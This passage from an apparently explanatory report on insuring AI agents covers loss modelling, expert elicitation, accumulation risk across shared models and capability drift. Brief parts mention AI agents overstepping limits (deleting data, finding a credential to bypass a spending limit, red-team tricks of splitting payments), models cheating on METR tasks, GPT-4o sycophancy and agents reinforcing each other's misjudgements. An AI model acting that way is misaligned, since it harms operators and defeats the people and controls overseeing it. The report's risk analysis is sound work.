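Here n is the number of years of records, and k is the number of years at which a company's own data and outside data count equally. For Poisson counts, k is the average rate across comparable companies divided by the variance of their true rates. If the companies are similar, the variance is small, so k is large and the outside rate gets most of the weight.

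Shevchenko and Wüthrich reach the same formula by Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution for the unknown rate (the prior) and updates it as data arrive. They use a gamma distribution, here with shape a and rate k, whose mean is a/k. After n years with m events, the shape becomes a + m and the rate k + n, so the new estimate is

(a + m)/(k + n)

Suppose that experts expect the fleet to have one loss above $10 million every ten years, and the operator encodes this as a gamma prior with shape 2 and rate 20. This prior has the same weight as 20 years of records with two such losses. Its 95% range is fairly wide, from one loss every 83 years to one every 3.6 years. The tail index of 1.2 fitted to the fleet's own costs implies one every 40 years, well within that range.

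The table compares this prior with a much more confident one that has the same mean, using shape 200 and rate 2,000.

| Events above $10 million in three years | Records alone | Open prior | Confident prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.087 a year | 0.100 a year |
| One | 0.333 a year | 0.130 a year | 0.100 a year |
| Three | 1.000 a year | 0.217 a year | 0.101 a year |

With the open prior, three years of records get a weight of 3/23, or 13%. Three years without an event lower the estimate slightly, and one event in that time raises it by about a third. With the confident prior, the weight is 0.15%, and even three events raise the estimate only from 0.1 to 0.101. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance of three or more events in three years would be about one in 280, so the operator ought to doubt the experts. But an insurer who saw only the 0.101 could not tell that the records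 conflict with the prior. The operator should therefore publish the prior next to the result and show how the result changes under a weaker one.

Experts account for the fourth input, controls, when they revise the distribution. Suppose the fleet has had one event, so the distribution has shape 3 and rate 23, and the operator then adds a spending limit that experts think will halve the risk. Doubling the rate to 46 would halve the estimate to 0.065, but it would also nearly halve the weight of the next year's records, just when the operator needs to find out whether the limit works. Halving the shape to 1.5 gives the same estimate and leaves that weight unchanged.

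### Joining three sources at once

Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk*, extended the two-source method above to three sources. They estimate the prior from industry data, then update it with a bank's own losses and expert opinions, treating each opinion as a noisy measurement of the bank's true rate.

In an example from Lambrigger and colleagues, the industry average is 0.5 losses a year, a bank's true rate is 0.6 and its expert's estimate is 0.7. The bank happens to have no losses in its first four years. Its records alone give a rate of zero, the records and industry data together give 0.32, and adding the expert gives 0.50. If the expert says 0.4 instead, the result is 0.38, which is still closer to the true rate than the estimate without the expert. Lambrigger and colleagues present this as evidence that the method works even when the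 expert is mistaken, but both of their experts are wrong by a third or less. If the expert had said 0.04, the same formula would give 0.12, which is much further from the true rate than the estimate without the expert.

For lognormal costs, the combined estimate of the average log cost is a weighted average of the three sources, with weights proportional to

1/σ₀² for outside data, n/σ² for the n own losses, and M/ξ² for the M experts

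where σ₀ measures how much companies differ, σ how much individual losses vary and ξ how far a typical expert is from the truth. Take the fleet's 25 known costs with σ = 1, and set σ₀ and ξ to 0.5. With one expert, the fleet's own costs get 76% of the weight and the other two sources 12% each. With ten experts, the experts get 58% and the fleet's own costs only 36%.

That calculation treats the ten opinions as independent. Lambrigger and colleagues concede that real experts tend to err in the same direction, so adding more experts can't remove the error. They also assume that experts are right on average and form their opinions without seeing the bank's losses. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) notes that if the experts have seen the losses, the model has to treat opinions and losses jointly. Most people qualified to judge AI agents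 have probably read about PocketOS, so adding their opinions to a dataset that includes PocketOS would partly count it twice.

Outside data can also change the tail. Shevchenko and Wüthrich put a gamma prior on the Pareto tail index α. If the operator borrows the index of 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette found for stolen identities and gives it the weight of ten losses, the combined estimate is

α = (10 + 25)/(10/0.7 + 25/1.2) = 1.0

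and the fleet's 1,000-year loss rises from $147 million to about $1 billion. Shevchenko and Wüthrich suggest restricting α to values above 1 if the modeller wants a finite expected loss. This is convenient, but it settles by assumption a question that the fleet's records leave open.

### Which outside losses resemble agent incidents

Four kinds of outside data are obvious candidates for agents.

| Source | What it shares with agent incidents | What it lacks |
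|---|---|---|
| Cyber insurance claims | Dollar costs of restoring data and interrupted business | Many losses without an intruder; any count of agent tasks |
| VERIS Community Database, a public catalogue of security incidents | A consistent record of who did what to which system, including staff errors | Dollar costs for most incidents; any measure of exposure |
| Software outages | Fast, accidental failures that can affect many customers | Decisions made by an agent; published costs in most cases |
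| Professional liability claims | Faulty work done for a client, with a long claims history | The speed of software; the professional firm's own losses |

Xu and colleagues use the VERIS database only to check that their categories cover the ways companies lose money. This is sensible because a record of how a loss happened can be useful even when nobody knows its cost.

Software failures may give the best idea of how quickly an agent could cause a large loss. Xu and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 when faulty software flooded the market with orders. A human broker could hardly have placed that many in that time. But the loss also depended on Knight's access to the stock market, so it would be a poor guide to the losses an agent that answers customers' emails could cause.

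Professional liability claims are more useful for estimating what a client might recover after bad advice than for estimating how many clients an agent's mistake would affect. They would understate that number, because an accountant who misunderstands a tax rule may repeat the mistake for 50 clients, while an agent could repeat it for 50,000 before anyone noticed.

None of these sources provides a frequency per agent task. Insurers might find some of the missing data in their own files, among AI losses recorded under other categories.

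### Rescaling losses from larger and smaller firms

A smaller company has to adjust a larger one's loss count for exposure before using it. Shevchenko and Wüthrich measure a bank's exposure by its gross income, for example, and Lambrigger and colleagues also suggest the number of transactions or staff.

Suppose other operators ran 200 million similar tasks, equal to 20 years of the fleet's activity, and had one loss above $10 million. Adding this record to the open prior and three quiet years gives an estimated rate of (2 + 0 + 1)/(20 + 3 + 20), or 0.070 a year. An operator who doubts that the tasks are comparable could give the outside record half weight, which raises the estimate to 0.076. With data from enough operators, a modeller can estimate how much the operators' true rates differ and use that to set the weight.

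The size of each loss may need adjusting too. A common approach assumes that losses grow with some power b of company size:

rescaled loss = loss × (own size/other firm's size)^b

A $20 million loss at a company ten times the operator's size scales down to $2 million if the exponent b is 1, but only to about $11 million if b is 0.25, so it still counts as a loss above $10 million. The right exponent probably depends on the type of incident. The cost of telling customers about a leak grows with the number of customers, while the size of a mistaken payment depends more on the agent's spending limit than on the company's revenue. Multiplying every loss by the same factor leaves the tail index unchanged, so rescaling can't correct for a source whose tail is too heavy or too light.

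### How experts go wrong

In a scenario workshop, a facilitator describes an event and asks experts for its likely frequency and cost, with a range for each. The modeller then finds a distribution that matches the answers. In Shevchenko and Wüthrich's example, an expert's best estimate is 0.5 events a year, with a two-thirds chance that the true rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Fitting a gamma prior to these answers gives a shape of 3.4 and a rate of 6.8.

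Psychologists have documented several errors in such judgements, including anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. The median answer was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. Opening a scenario workshop with last year's figure risks the same effect.

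People also give ranges that are too narrow. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked for ranges that would contain the truth 98% of the time, the truth fell outside more than 40% of them. In a loss model, this error makes the prior narrower than the experts' knowledge justifies.

Vivid events also distort estimates. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, which actually killed about 20 times as many. Experts who have just read about a deleted database may overestimate how often agents delete databases and overlook an agent that overpays suppliers a little at a time.

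Roger Cooke's method tests experts by asking them for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on questions whose answers the facilitator already knows. Each expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly or worse. On ten questions, an expert whose 5% to 95% ranges contain all ten answers scores about 0.55, compared with about 0.10 for six answers and 0.002 for four. These scores assume that the answers inside and outside the ranges are each split evenly above and below the expert's medians. The method gives more weight to experts who score well and whose ranges are also informative. However, questions with known answers mostly concern ordinary events, and an expert who is good at judging $50,000 losses may be no better than others at judging $50 million ones.

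### Putting numbers on AI risk

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has done some of the most detailed expert elicitation on AI so far. Its studies cover people who use AI for cyberattacks, not accidents caused by a company's own agents, but they show how the method works with little data.

The organisation began with a pilot. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked seven security experts how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy working malware. The experts were told which tasks in a hacking benchmark a hypothetical model could solve, gave estimates, discussed them and then estimated again. Against a baseline of 25% without AI, the average estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Individual answers differed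 widely, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misread the question. All the experts saw the baseline first, so anchoring may partly explain why the estimates for existing models stayed close to it.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, then set out a fuller model:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

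The first three terms make up a frequency and the last is a severity. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The experts followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which each gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess and a confidence level, to reduce overconfidence.

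One scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. On the scenario both groups assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human and simulated estimates of how much AI raises total risk could differ more than tenfold.

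The human experts also varied in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges for estimates that were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. It measures consistency rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

Current AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, which often replaced wide, skewed ranges with narrow, symmetric ones. This removes part of the upper tail and so lowers the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

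The treatment of severity is the part an insurer should trust least. The model fits damage to a PERT distribution, which has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and the mean

(minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum)/6

With a minimum of $50,000, a most likely value of $200,000 and a maximum of $5 million, the mean is $975,000. Raising the maximum to $50 million raises the mean to $8.5 million, so the expected damage depends mostly on the maximum, which experts find hardest to judge. A distribution with a maximum also can't have a true power-law tail. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that modelling it separately would be more accurate.

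Panels of simulated experts are inexpensive, but their opinions are not independent when one model plays every expert. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate such panels, cites earlier work in which simulated ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings and had a positive bias.

A larger panel doesn't solve the problem if the question is too broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. The highest figure, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, would mean about one catastrophe every 21 years at a constant rate. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but with stricter definitions. One required 800 million deaths, while Saeri and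 colleagues counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Even if the figures were calibrated, a loss model couldn't use them directly, because the 21.5% covers outcomes with entirely different losses.

The fleet's operator can ask narrower questions, such as how often reviewers would miss a payment above $10 million. But splitting the problem into more steps adds correlations that the model has to account for. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, which most current models assume to be zero. If an agent's payment error looks plausible, it is both more likely to pass review and slower to come to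 light afterwards, so multiplying separate estimates for those steps would understate the probability of a large loss.

### What red teaming can show about the worst case

Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, can replace some of this guesswork. If testers get a copy of the fleet's payment agent to send $40 million, the operator knows that the maximum loss in the model must be at least that large. A controlled test could also establish whether the access that OpenAI's agent gained in the Medicare breach would have led to patient records.

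Like other test results, a successful attack doesn't show how often the failure would happen in ordinary work. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, not how likely or costly its use would be.

Red teaming is probably most valuable for testing whether loss limits hold. Suppose the fleet has a tail index of 1.2 and a control that caps the loss from each incident at $1 million. If the control works, the 1,000-year loss falls from about $150 million to about $8 million. No realistic amount of extra loss data would change the estimate that much. Testers could try splitting one large payment into many small ones, or look for a credential that bypasses the limit, like the token the PocketOS agent found.

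If testers find no way around a limit, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find one that exists. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that a way around the limit exists. If the testers would find it 80% of the time, their failure to find one lowers the chance to 8%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 26%. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers conduct or require red teaming, much as cyber insurers use penetration tests. An insurer that does so should also ask for the testers' detection rate, which the operator can estimate by planting known weaknesses and measuring the share the testers find.

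## Many agents running on the same model

If a red team finds a trick that gets one operator's agent past its spending limit, the trick may also work on other agents built on the same AI model. An insurer that covers 1,000 such operators faces accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses at many insured organisations at once, even careful ones.

### How losses arrive together

Trout and colleagues distinguish three forms of accumulation. One is a single point of failure, a component that many organisations depend on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind over 80% of enterprise deployments, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on. Software built on the models can also be a single point of failure. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer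 data.

A single outside event can affect many organisations even if they share no supplier. If an appeal court makes companies liable for their agents' bad advice, claims become more expensive for all of them at once. An attacker might also find a prompt that gets past the safeguards of many different models.

In a cascade, agents make each other's errors worse. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which two agents received the same scam and both correctly judged it fake. They agreed with each other without checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. In a larger population, such feedback could resemble a flash crash, in which trading programs react to each other's sales.

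An insurer can look for single points of failure by asking its customers which suppliers they use. It would learn little from the answers about cascades, which depend on which agents interact and how they respond.

### Why more customers don't help

Insurers normally reduce risk by adding customers, although this can fail even for independent losses if their tails are heavy enough. If N customers have independent losses, each with variance σ², their average loss has variance σ²/N, which approaches zero as N grows.

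Xu and colleagues add a common shock to this picture. Let Z equal 1 in a year with a shared failure, which has probability q, and 0 in any other year. A customer's expected loss is μ₀ in an ordinary year and μ₁ in a year with a shared failure, with variances σ₀² and σ₁². Once Z is known, the customers' losses are independent. The variance of the average loss Ȳ then splits into two parts:

Var(Ȳ) = E[Var(Ȳ | Z)] + Var(E[Ȳ | Z])

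The first part is the customers' separate bad luck. It equals ((1 − q)σ₀² + qσ₁²)/N and disappears as N grows. The second part comes from the kind of year it is. The expected average is μ₀ with probability 1 − q and μ₁ with probability q, and a quantity that takes two values μ₁ − μ₀ apart with those probabilities has variance q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)². N does not appear in it, so for a large portfolio

Var(Ȳ) → q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

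Suppose that 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. In one version, their losses are independent. In the other, a single event with a yearly probability q of 0.5% causes a loss for every operator, and each has a further 0.5% chance of a loss of its own.

| | Independent losses | Half the chance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $10 million | $10 million |
| Typical total in a year without a shared failure | $10 million | $5 million |
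| VaR, 99% | $18 million | $12 million |
| VaR, 99.9% | $21 million | $1 billion |
| Standard deviation of the average loss, 1,000 operators | $3,150 | $70,200 |
| The same with 100,000 operators | $315 | $70,200 |

The 99.9% total jumps to $1 billion because the shared failure happens on average once in 200 years, more often than once in 1,000. But at the 99% level, the portfolio with the shared failure looks safer. Its claims record would probably look better too, because there is a 95% chance that ten years pass without a shared failure. In that case, an insurer would see average losses of about $5 million a year, half the true expected loss.

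Capital rules may also miss the danger. If the shared failure had a probability of 0.4% instead of 0.5%, and separate losses made up the difference, the 99.5% value at risk that the European Union requires would be about $15 million. Switzerland's 99% expected shortfall would be about $410 million, which would reflect the danger.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if an insurer's assets per customer stay below μ₁, its chance of ruin in a year is at least about q, however many customers it has. To reach μ₁ in the example, the insurer would have to hold nearly $1 million per customer, while each customer would pay a premium of little more than $10,000.

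The example is extreme because the shared failure costs every operator the full amount. The part of the standard deviation that remains as the number of operators grows is proportional to μ₁ − μ₀. If the same event hit only a tenth of the operators, that part would fall from about $70,000 to under $7,000. An insurer therefore needs to know how many agents would fail together.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

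Spreading customers across several AI providers would reduce accumulation if the providers' models failed independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make different mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

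Sharing a developer explained little of this agreement in the Stanford data, raising it by about 2 percentage points. Agreement was more than 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Kim and colleagues cite separate work by Goel and co-authors, which also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the pattern still holds for today's more accurate models, an operator that switches from one leading provider to another gains less independence than it might expect.

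Some of the agreement has innocent explanations. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models seem to share errors, because they would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring, which is closer to real use. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to screen résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if firms had picked applicants at random. Part of the gap is legitimate, since some applicants suit the job better than others, but it shows that a second opinion from another model may add little.

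None of this measures how often agents cause losses at the same time. Two companies' agents might both approve the same forged invoice, but both losses happen in the same week only if a fraudster sends it to both companies that week. Shared weaknesses therefore matter most when something outside the models, such as an attacker, triggers them all at once.

### One faulty update

The best-documented recent case of a single point of failure is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve an AI agent. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent customers an update for Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

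CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature released in February that expected 21 inputs when Falcon supplied only 20. Tests and the first updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. One of July's updates required the program to check that input, and Falcon crashed Windows by trying to read past the end of its list. By then, the flaw had been on customers' machines for months, through several successful updates.

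CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, but it took ten days to get roughly 99% of the affected software back online. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them and cost them an average of $44 million each. The same outage cost airlines an average of $143 million each and manufacturers $6 million. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta's chief executive put the airline's cost at $500 million, more than half of Parametrix's estimate for all six airlines in the group.

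Insurers paid for only a small part of this. Parametrix expected policies to cover 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion. *A Closer Look* (2024), by Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, put the industry's insured loss at $300 million to $1 billion. The modelling firm CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion. Early estimates also differ on the total economic loss. Guidewire Cyence, another modeller, put it at $1 billion to $3 billion, well below Parametrix's figure for 125 companies.

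Policy terms explain much of the gap between economic and insured losses. Cyber policies typically pay for lost business only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, and many companies had recovered by then. Large companies also have high deductibles. Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. It also destroyed no data, so there was little to restore. A faulty update that made agents delete records could cost insurers more per customer, because the records would still be missing after the update was fixed and the waiting period had passed.

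The data service PCS still classified the CrowdStrike outage as a catastrophe, which means it expected insured losses above $250 million, according to Artemis' *PCS designates CrowdStrike as a cyber catastrophe loss event*. But a year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* cited industry sources who said the financial impact had been negligible.

CyberCube judged that the industry should expect a loss of this size every two to six years, but also thought this one could be the largest single loss in 20 years of dedicated cyber insurance. If such losses happened once every six years on average, the chance of going 20 years without one would be about 4%. Both statements can be true because the market was far smaller for most of that time, so a modeller can't find the current rate simply by counting past cyber disasters.

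### Simulating disasters that have not happened

The catastrophe models that insurers use for storms and earthquakes avoid this problem by including what Guy Carpenter (2026) calls "physically plausible but unobserved events". Such a model replaces the loss history with four components:

- a catalogue of simulated events, each with a yearly rate;
- an exposure map, which lists the customers each event would reach;
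- a vulnerability model, which estimates the damage to each of those customers;
- the policy terms, which determine how much of the damage the insurer pays.

If event j would cause customer i a loss of Xᵢⱼ, and that customer has a deductible Dᵢ and a limit Cᵢ, the insurer pays

Lⱼ = Σᵢ min(max(Xᵢⱼ − Dᵢ, 0), Cᵢ)

If event j occurs at a yearly rate νⱼ and the insurer pays Lⱼ each time, the expected annual loss is Σⱼ νⱼLⱼ. The yearly rate of events for which the insurer pays more than x is the sum of νⱼ over all events with Lⱼ > x.

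An agent version might contain events like these, invented for an insurer with 1,000 customers:

| Event | Average frequency | Customers using the component | Customers with a claim | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model update causes agents to delete live data | Once in 200 years | 300 | 30 without separate backups | 30 × $1 million = $30 million |
| Malicious instructions spread through a shared email tool | Once in 50 years | 400 | 20 whose agents can send payments | 20 × $500,000 = $10 million |
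| A model provider goes offline for two days | Once in 10 years | 300 | 50 without a second provider | 50 × $100,000 = $5 million |

The expected annual loss is $850,000, most of it from the outage. An event costing at least $10 million happens about once in 40 years. The two columns of customer counts matter most. An insurer that knew only which model each customer used would have to guess how many of the 300 could lose live data. If it assumed all of them could, it would estimate the cost of the first event at $300 million instead of $30 million.

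Data on which companies' agents share a model, and what they use it for, is hard to get. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum point out in *AI Catastrophe Risk* that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. Questionnaires help only partly, because companies' use of AI changes quickly. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depend on the same models, cloud services and tools. Modeling cascades would require still more data, because a list of the customers each event reaches doesn't capture how agents respond to each other. To model those responses, Trout and colleagues want a map of which agents interact and how much traffic passes between them.

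When a catalogue of simulated events lacks the one modellers need, they can adapt similar ones. To estimate losses from the CrowdStrike outage, Guy Carpenter's analysts adjusted the most similar events for the Windows versions affected, CrowdStrike's market share, and the speed and length of the outage. They counted only lost business and ran the result at several intensities. Some vendors' catalogues would have been little help because they contain only malicious events. Such catalogues would also omit accidents in which an agent deletes data without an attacker.

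The event rates are the weakest part. Hurricane modellers have physics and more than a century of storm records, while a rate for faulty model updates would rest mainly on expert judgement. Guy Carpenter found that cyber vendors' models disagree more about medium-sized, fairly frequent events than about extreme ones. Insurers can check only the medium-sized events against experience, so the vendors' closer agreement about extremes is not very reassuring.

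### Is an AI model a single point of failure?

Analysts at Guy Carpenter told a meeting of actuaries in 2025 that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modellers. They said companies did not use AI widely enough, or depend on it for enough of their revenue, for a failure to resemble the loss of a major cloud service. Instead, they expected AI to make ordinary attacks more frequent and more damaging. They had consulted CyberCube and Cyence, and both agreed, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*.

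The analysts allowed for exceptions. A ChatGPT outage could stop companies that rely on it, and a bug in a freely available model would reach every company that installed it. Guy Carpenter (2024) had already warned that a compromised vendor model could become a single point of failure for all its customers. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much such a failure would cost.

CyberCube's staff now put more weight on concentration. Laux and colleagues list foundation models, the general-purpose models that agents run on, among the single points of failure and expect accumulation to grow as companies depend on them more. In one of their examples, which involved no technical fault, Anthropic withdrew its model Fable 5 three days after releasing it in June 2026, and everyone who had built on it lost access at once. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July after negotiations with the US government.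 Guy Carpenter, now called Marsh Re, has also shifted its emphasis. In *Cyber risk in the age of AI*, Cordonnier and Davis (2026) write that AI makes fast-moving events in widely shared software more likely, and that the issue is "not simply severity" but correlation.

Trout and colleagues take a middle position. They consider accumulation risk from AI low for now, or manageable by excluding it from cover, but expect this to change quickly. They argue that most deployments are still too narrow for one failure to spread through a large portfolio. The 2025 argument rested on how many companies used AI and how much revenue depended on it, and it is weaker now because business spending on the leading AI models more than tripled that year. However, the firms that warn of growing concentration also sell the risk models and advice that insurers would buy in response.

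### What makes shared failures smaller

Most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from a second provider, according to Trout and colleagues. A backup works well during an outage because the application can detect that the first model has stopped responding. It doesn't help when the first model responds normally but with a harmful command, such as one to delete a database. A backup can also fail if thousands of applications switch to it in the same minute, so Trout and colleagues suggest shared rules for spreading the demand.

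An insurer can also spread its customers across providers. Suppose the 1,000 operators are split equally among three providers, each with an independent 0.5% chance a year of a failure that hits all its users. The 99.9% total falls from $1 billion to about $340 million. But the chance of at least one failure rises to about 1.5% a year, so the 99% total rises from $12 million to about $340 million. Large losses become more common, but each is about a third the size, so the insurer may be able to survive one. Spreading customers helps less if the three models share a weakness, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest they might.

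Staggered updates limit how many operators a fault reaches. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of update to successively larger groups, pausing at each stage to look for problems. It also gave customers more control over when they receive updates. Suppose that the shared failure in the original example always comes from an update, that each update reaches 1% of operators first, and that monitoring catches 90% of faults at that stage. The 99.9% total drops from $1 billion to about $18 million. The 99.9% expected shortfall is still about $510 million, because the faults that monitoring misses reach every operator.

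Monitoring would catch a crash far more easily than a subtle change in behaviour. OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable in 2025 and took a week to reverse the change, after many users had found the model sycophantic. An update that made agents slightly too willing to approve invoices might pass every stage unnoticed. But Guy Carpenter warns that delaying security updates leaves customers open to new attacks, and Trout and colleagues count rapid patching as a benefit of AI, because flaws have less time to spread. Rapid security updates can also cause incidents, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did.

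To contain cascades, Trout and colleagues propose circuit breakers that would slow or isolate groups of agents that behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. Stopping thousands of agents at once would itself be a shared outage, but it would usually cause smaller losses than the cascade, since companies can resume interrupted work more easily than they can recover deleted records or stolen money.

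## Pricing a risk that changes faster than its records grow

When a provider updates an AI model, every agent that runs on it changes at once. Even if the update causes no incidents, an insurer's past claims now come from agents that nobody uses any more. Actuaries have long dealt with slower versions of this problem, known as drift, in car and property insurance.

### Bringing old losses up to date

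Actuaries trend past losses by restating them at present costs. If costs rise 10% a year, a $50,000 loss from two years ago counts as $60,500 today. But trending can't restore losses that nobody recorded. The hypothetical fleet's operator records only incidents that cost more than $10,000, so its records omit a $9,000 incident from two years ago that would cost $10,890 now. After trending, the two-year-old records are complete only above $12,100. Rising costs also push more incidents above any fixed amount, which can look like rising frequency. With a Pareto tail index α of 1.5, 10% inflation increases the number of incidents above that amount by 1.1^1.5 − 1, or about 15% a year.

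Actuaries also divide by exposure, so that growth in activity doesn't look like growth in risk. This works as long as a task in the old records was about as risky as a task today.

If it wasn't, they can give older data less weight. With a half-life of h, an incident from t months ago gets a weight of 2^(−t/h), and the weights over an endless record add up to

∫ 2^(−t/h) dt = h/ln 2, integrating over t from 0 to infinity

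A half-life of 8 months therefore leaves the equivalent of 11.5 months of data, however long the record is. The random error is the same as for an unweighted 23-month average, because older incidents still contribute a little. Eight months is a plausible half-life for agents because Trout and colleagues estimate that developing an agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about that long, compared with 10 years for cars and 45 for aeroplanes.

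For the fleet's ordinary incidents, 11.5 months of data is enough. But at α = 1.5 the fleet has a loss above $1 million only once in ten years. Just after such a loss, the weighted record would imply about one a year, ten times the true rate. The estimate would then halve every 8 months, drop below the true rate after 27 months and keep falling until the next large loss.

Weighted estimates also lag behind a trend. If the incident rate doubles every 16 months, the estimate is two-thirds of the current rate. The rate would keep rising during a one-year policy, so a premium based on that estimate would cover about half the expected claims.

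A short half-life helps new insurers. After two years, a newcomer's records carry 87.5% as much weight as an infinitely long record would. Trout and colleagues likewise expect insurers to quickly lose any advantage from private claims data.

### What changes about an agent

Several things can change at once, and each affects a different part of the loss model.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the model |
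|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider releases a new version | Failure rate changes for all its users at once |
| Permissions | The operator lets agents send payments | Frequency and severity rise together |
| Tasks | Agents take on day-long projects | Old and new task counts are no longer comparable |
| Safeguards | Reviewers start approving actions without reading them | More failures become losses |
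| Users | A company moves from a pilot to full use | Exposure jumps |
| Law | A court makes companies liable for agents' advice | Past incidents may cost more too |

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, treats an agent's autonomy as a main factor in its premium because autonomy affects both the number and size of claims. The same model is a modest risk when it drafts text for a person to check and a much greater one inside a payment system. An operator can switch it from the first use to the second mid-policy by changing one setting. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports the broker Lockton's warning that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective.

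A single trend factor would average changes in the risk even when they work in opposite directions. For example, a more reliable model fails less often, but the operator may stop reviewing payments in response.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast agents are changing. Its time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. Trout and colleagues cite the horizon's doubling time of about four months as a reason to distrust actuarial models. At that pace, the horizon grows eightfold during a one-year policy. With an 8-month half-life, the weighted data are 11.5 months old on average, so they describe agents with about a seventh of today's horizon.

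METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

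METR's earlier set of 228 tasks had become too easy to give precise figures, since only five of them take people 16 hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

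The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But equal proportional growth in the horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

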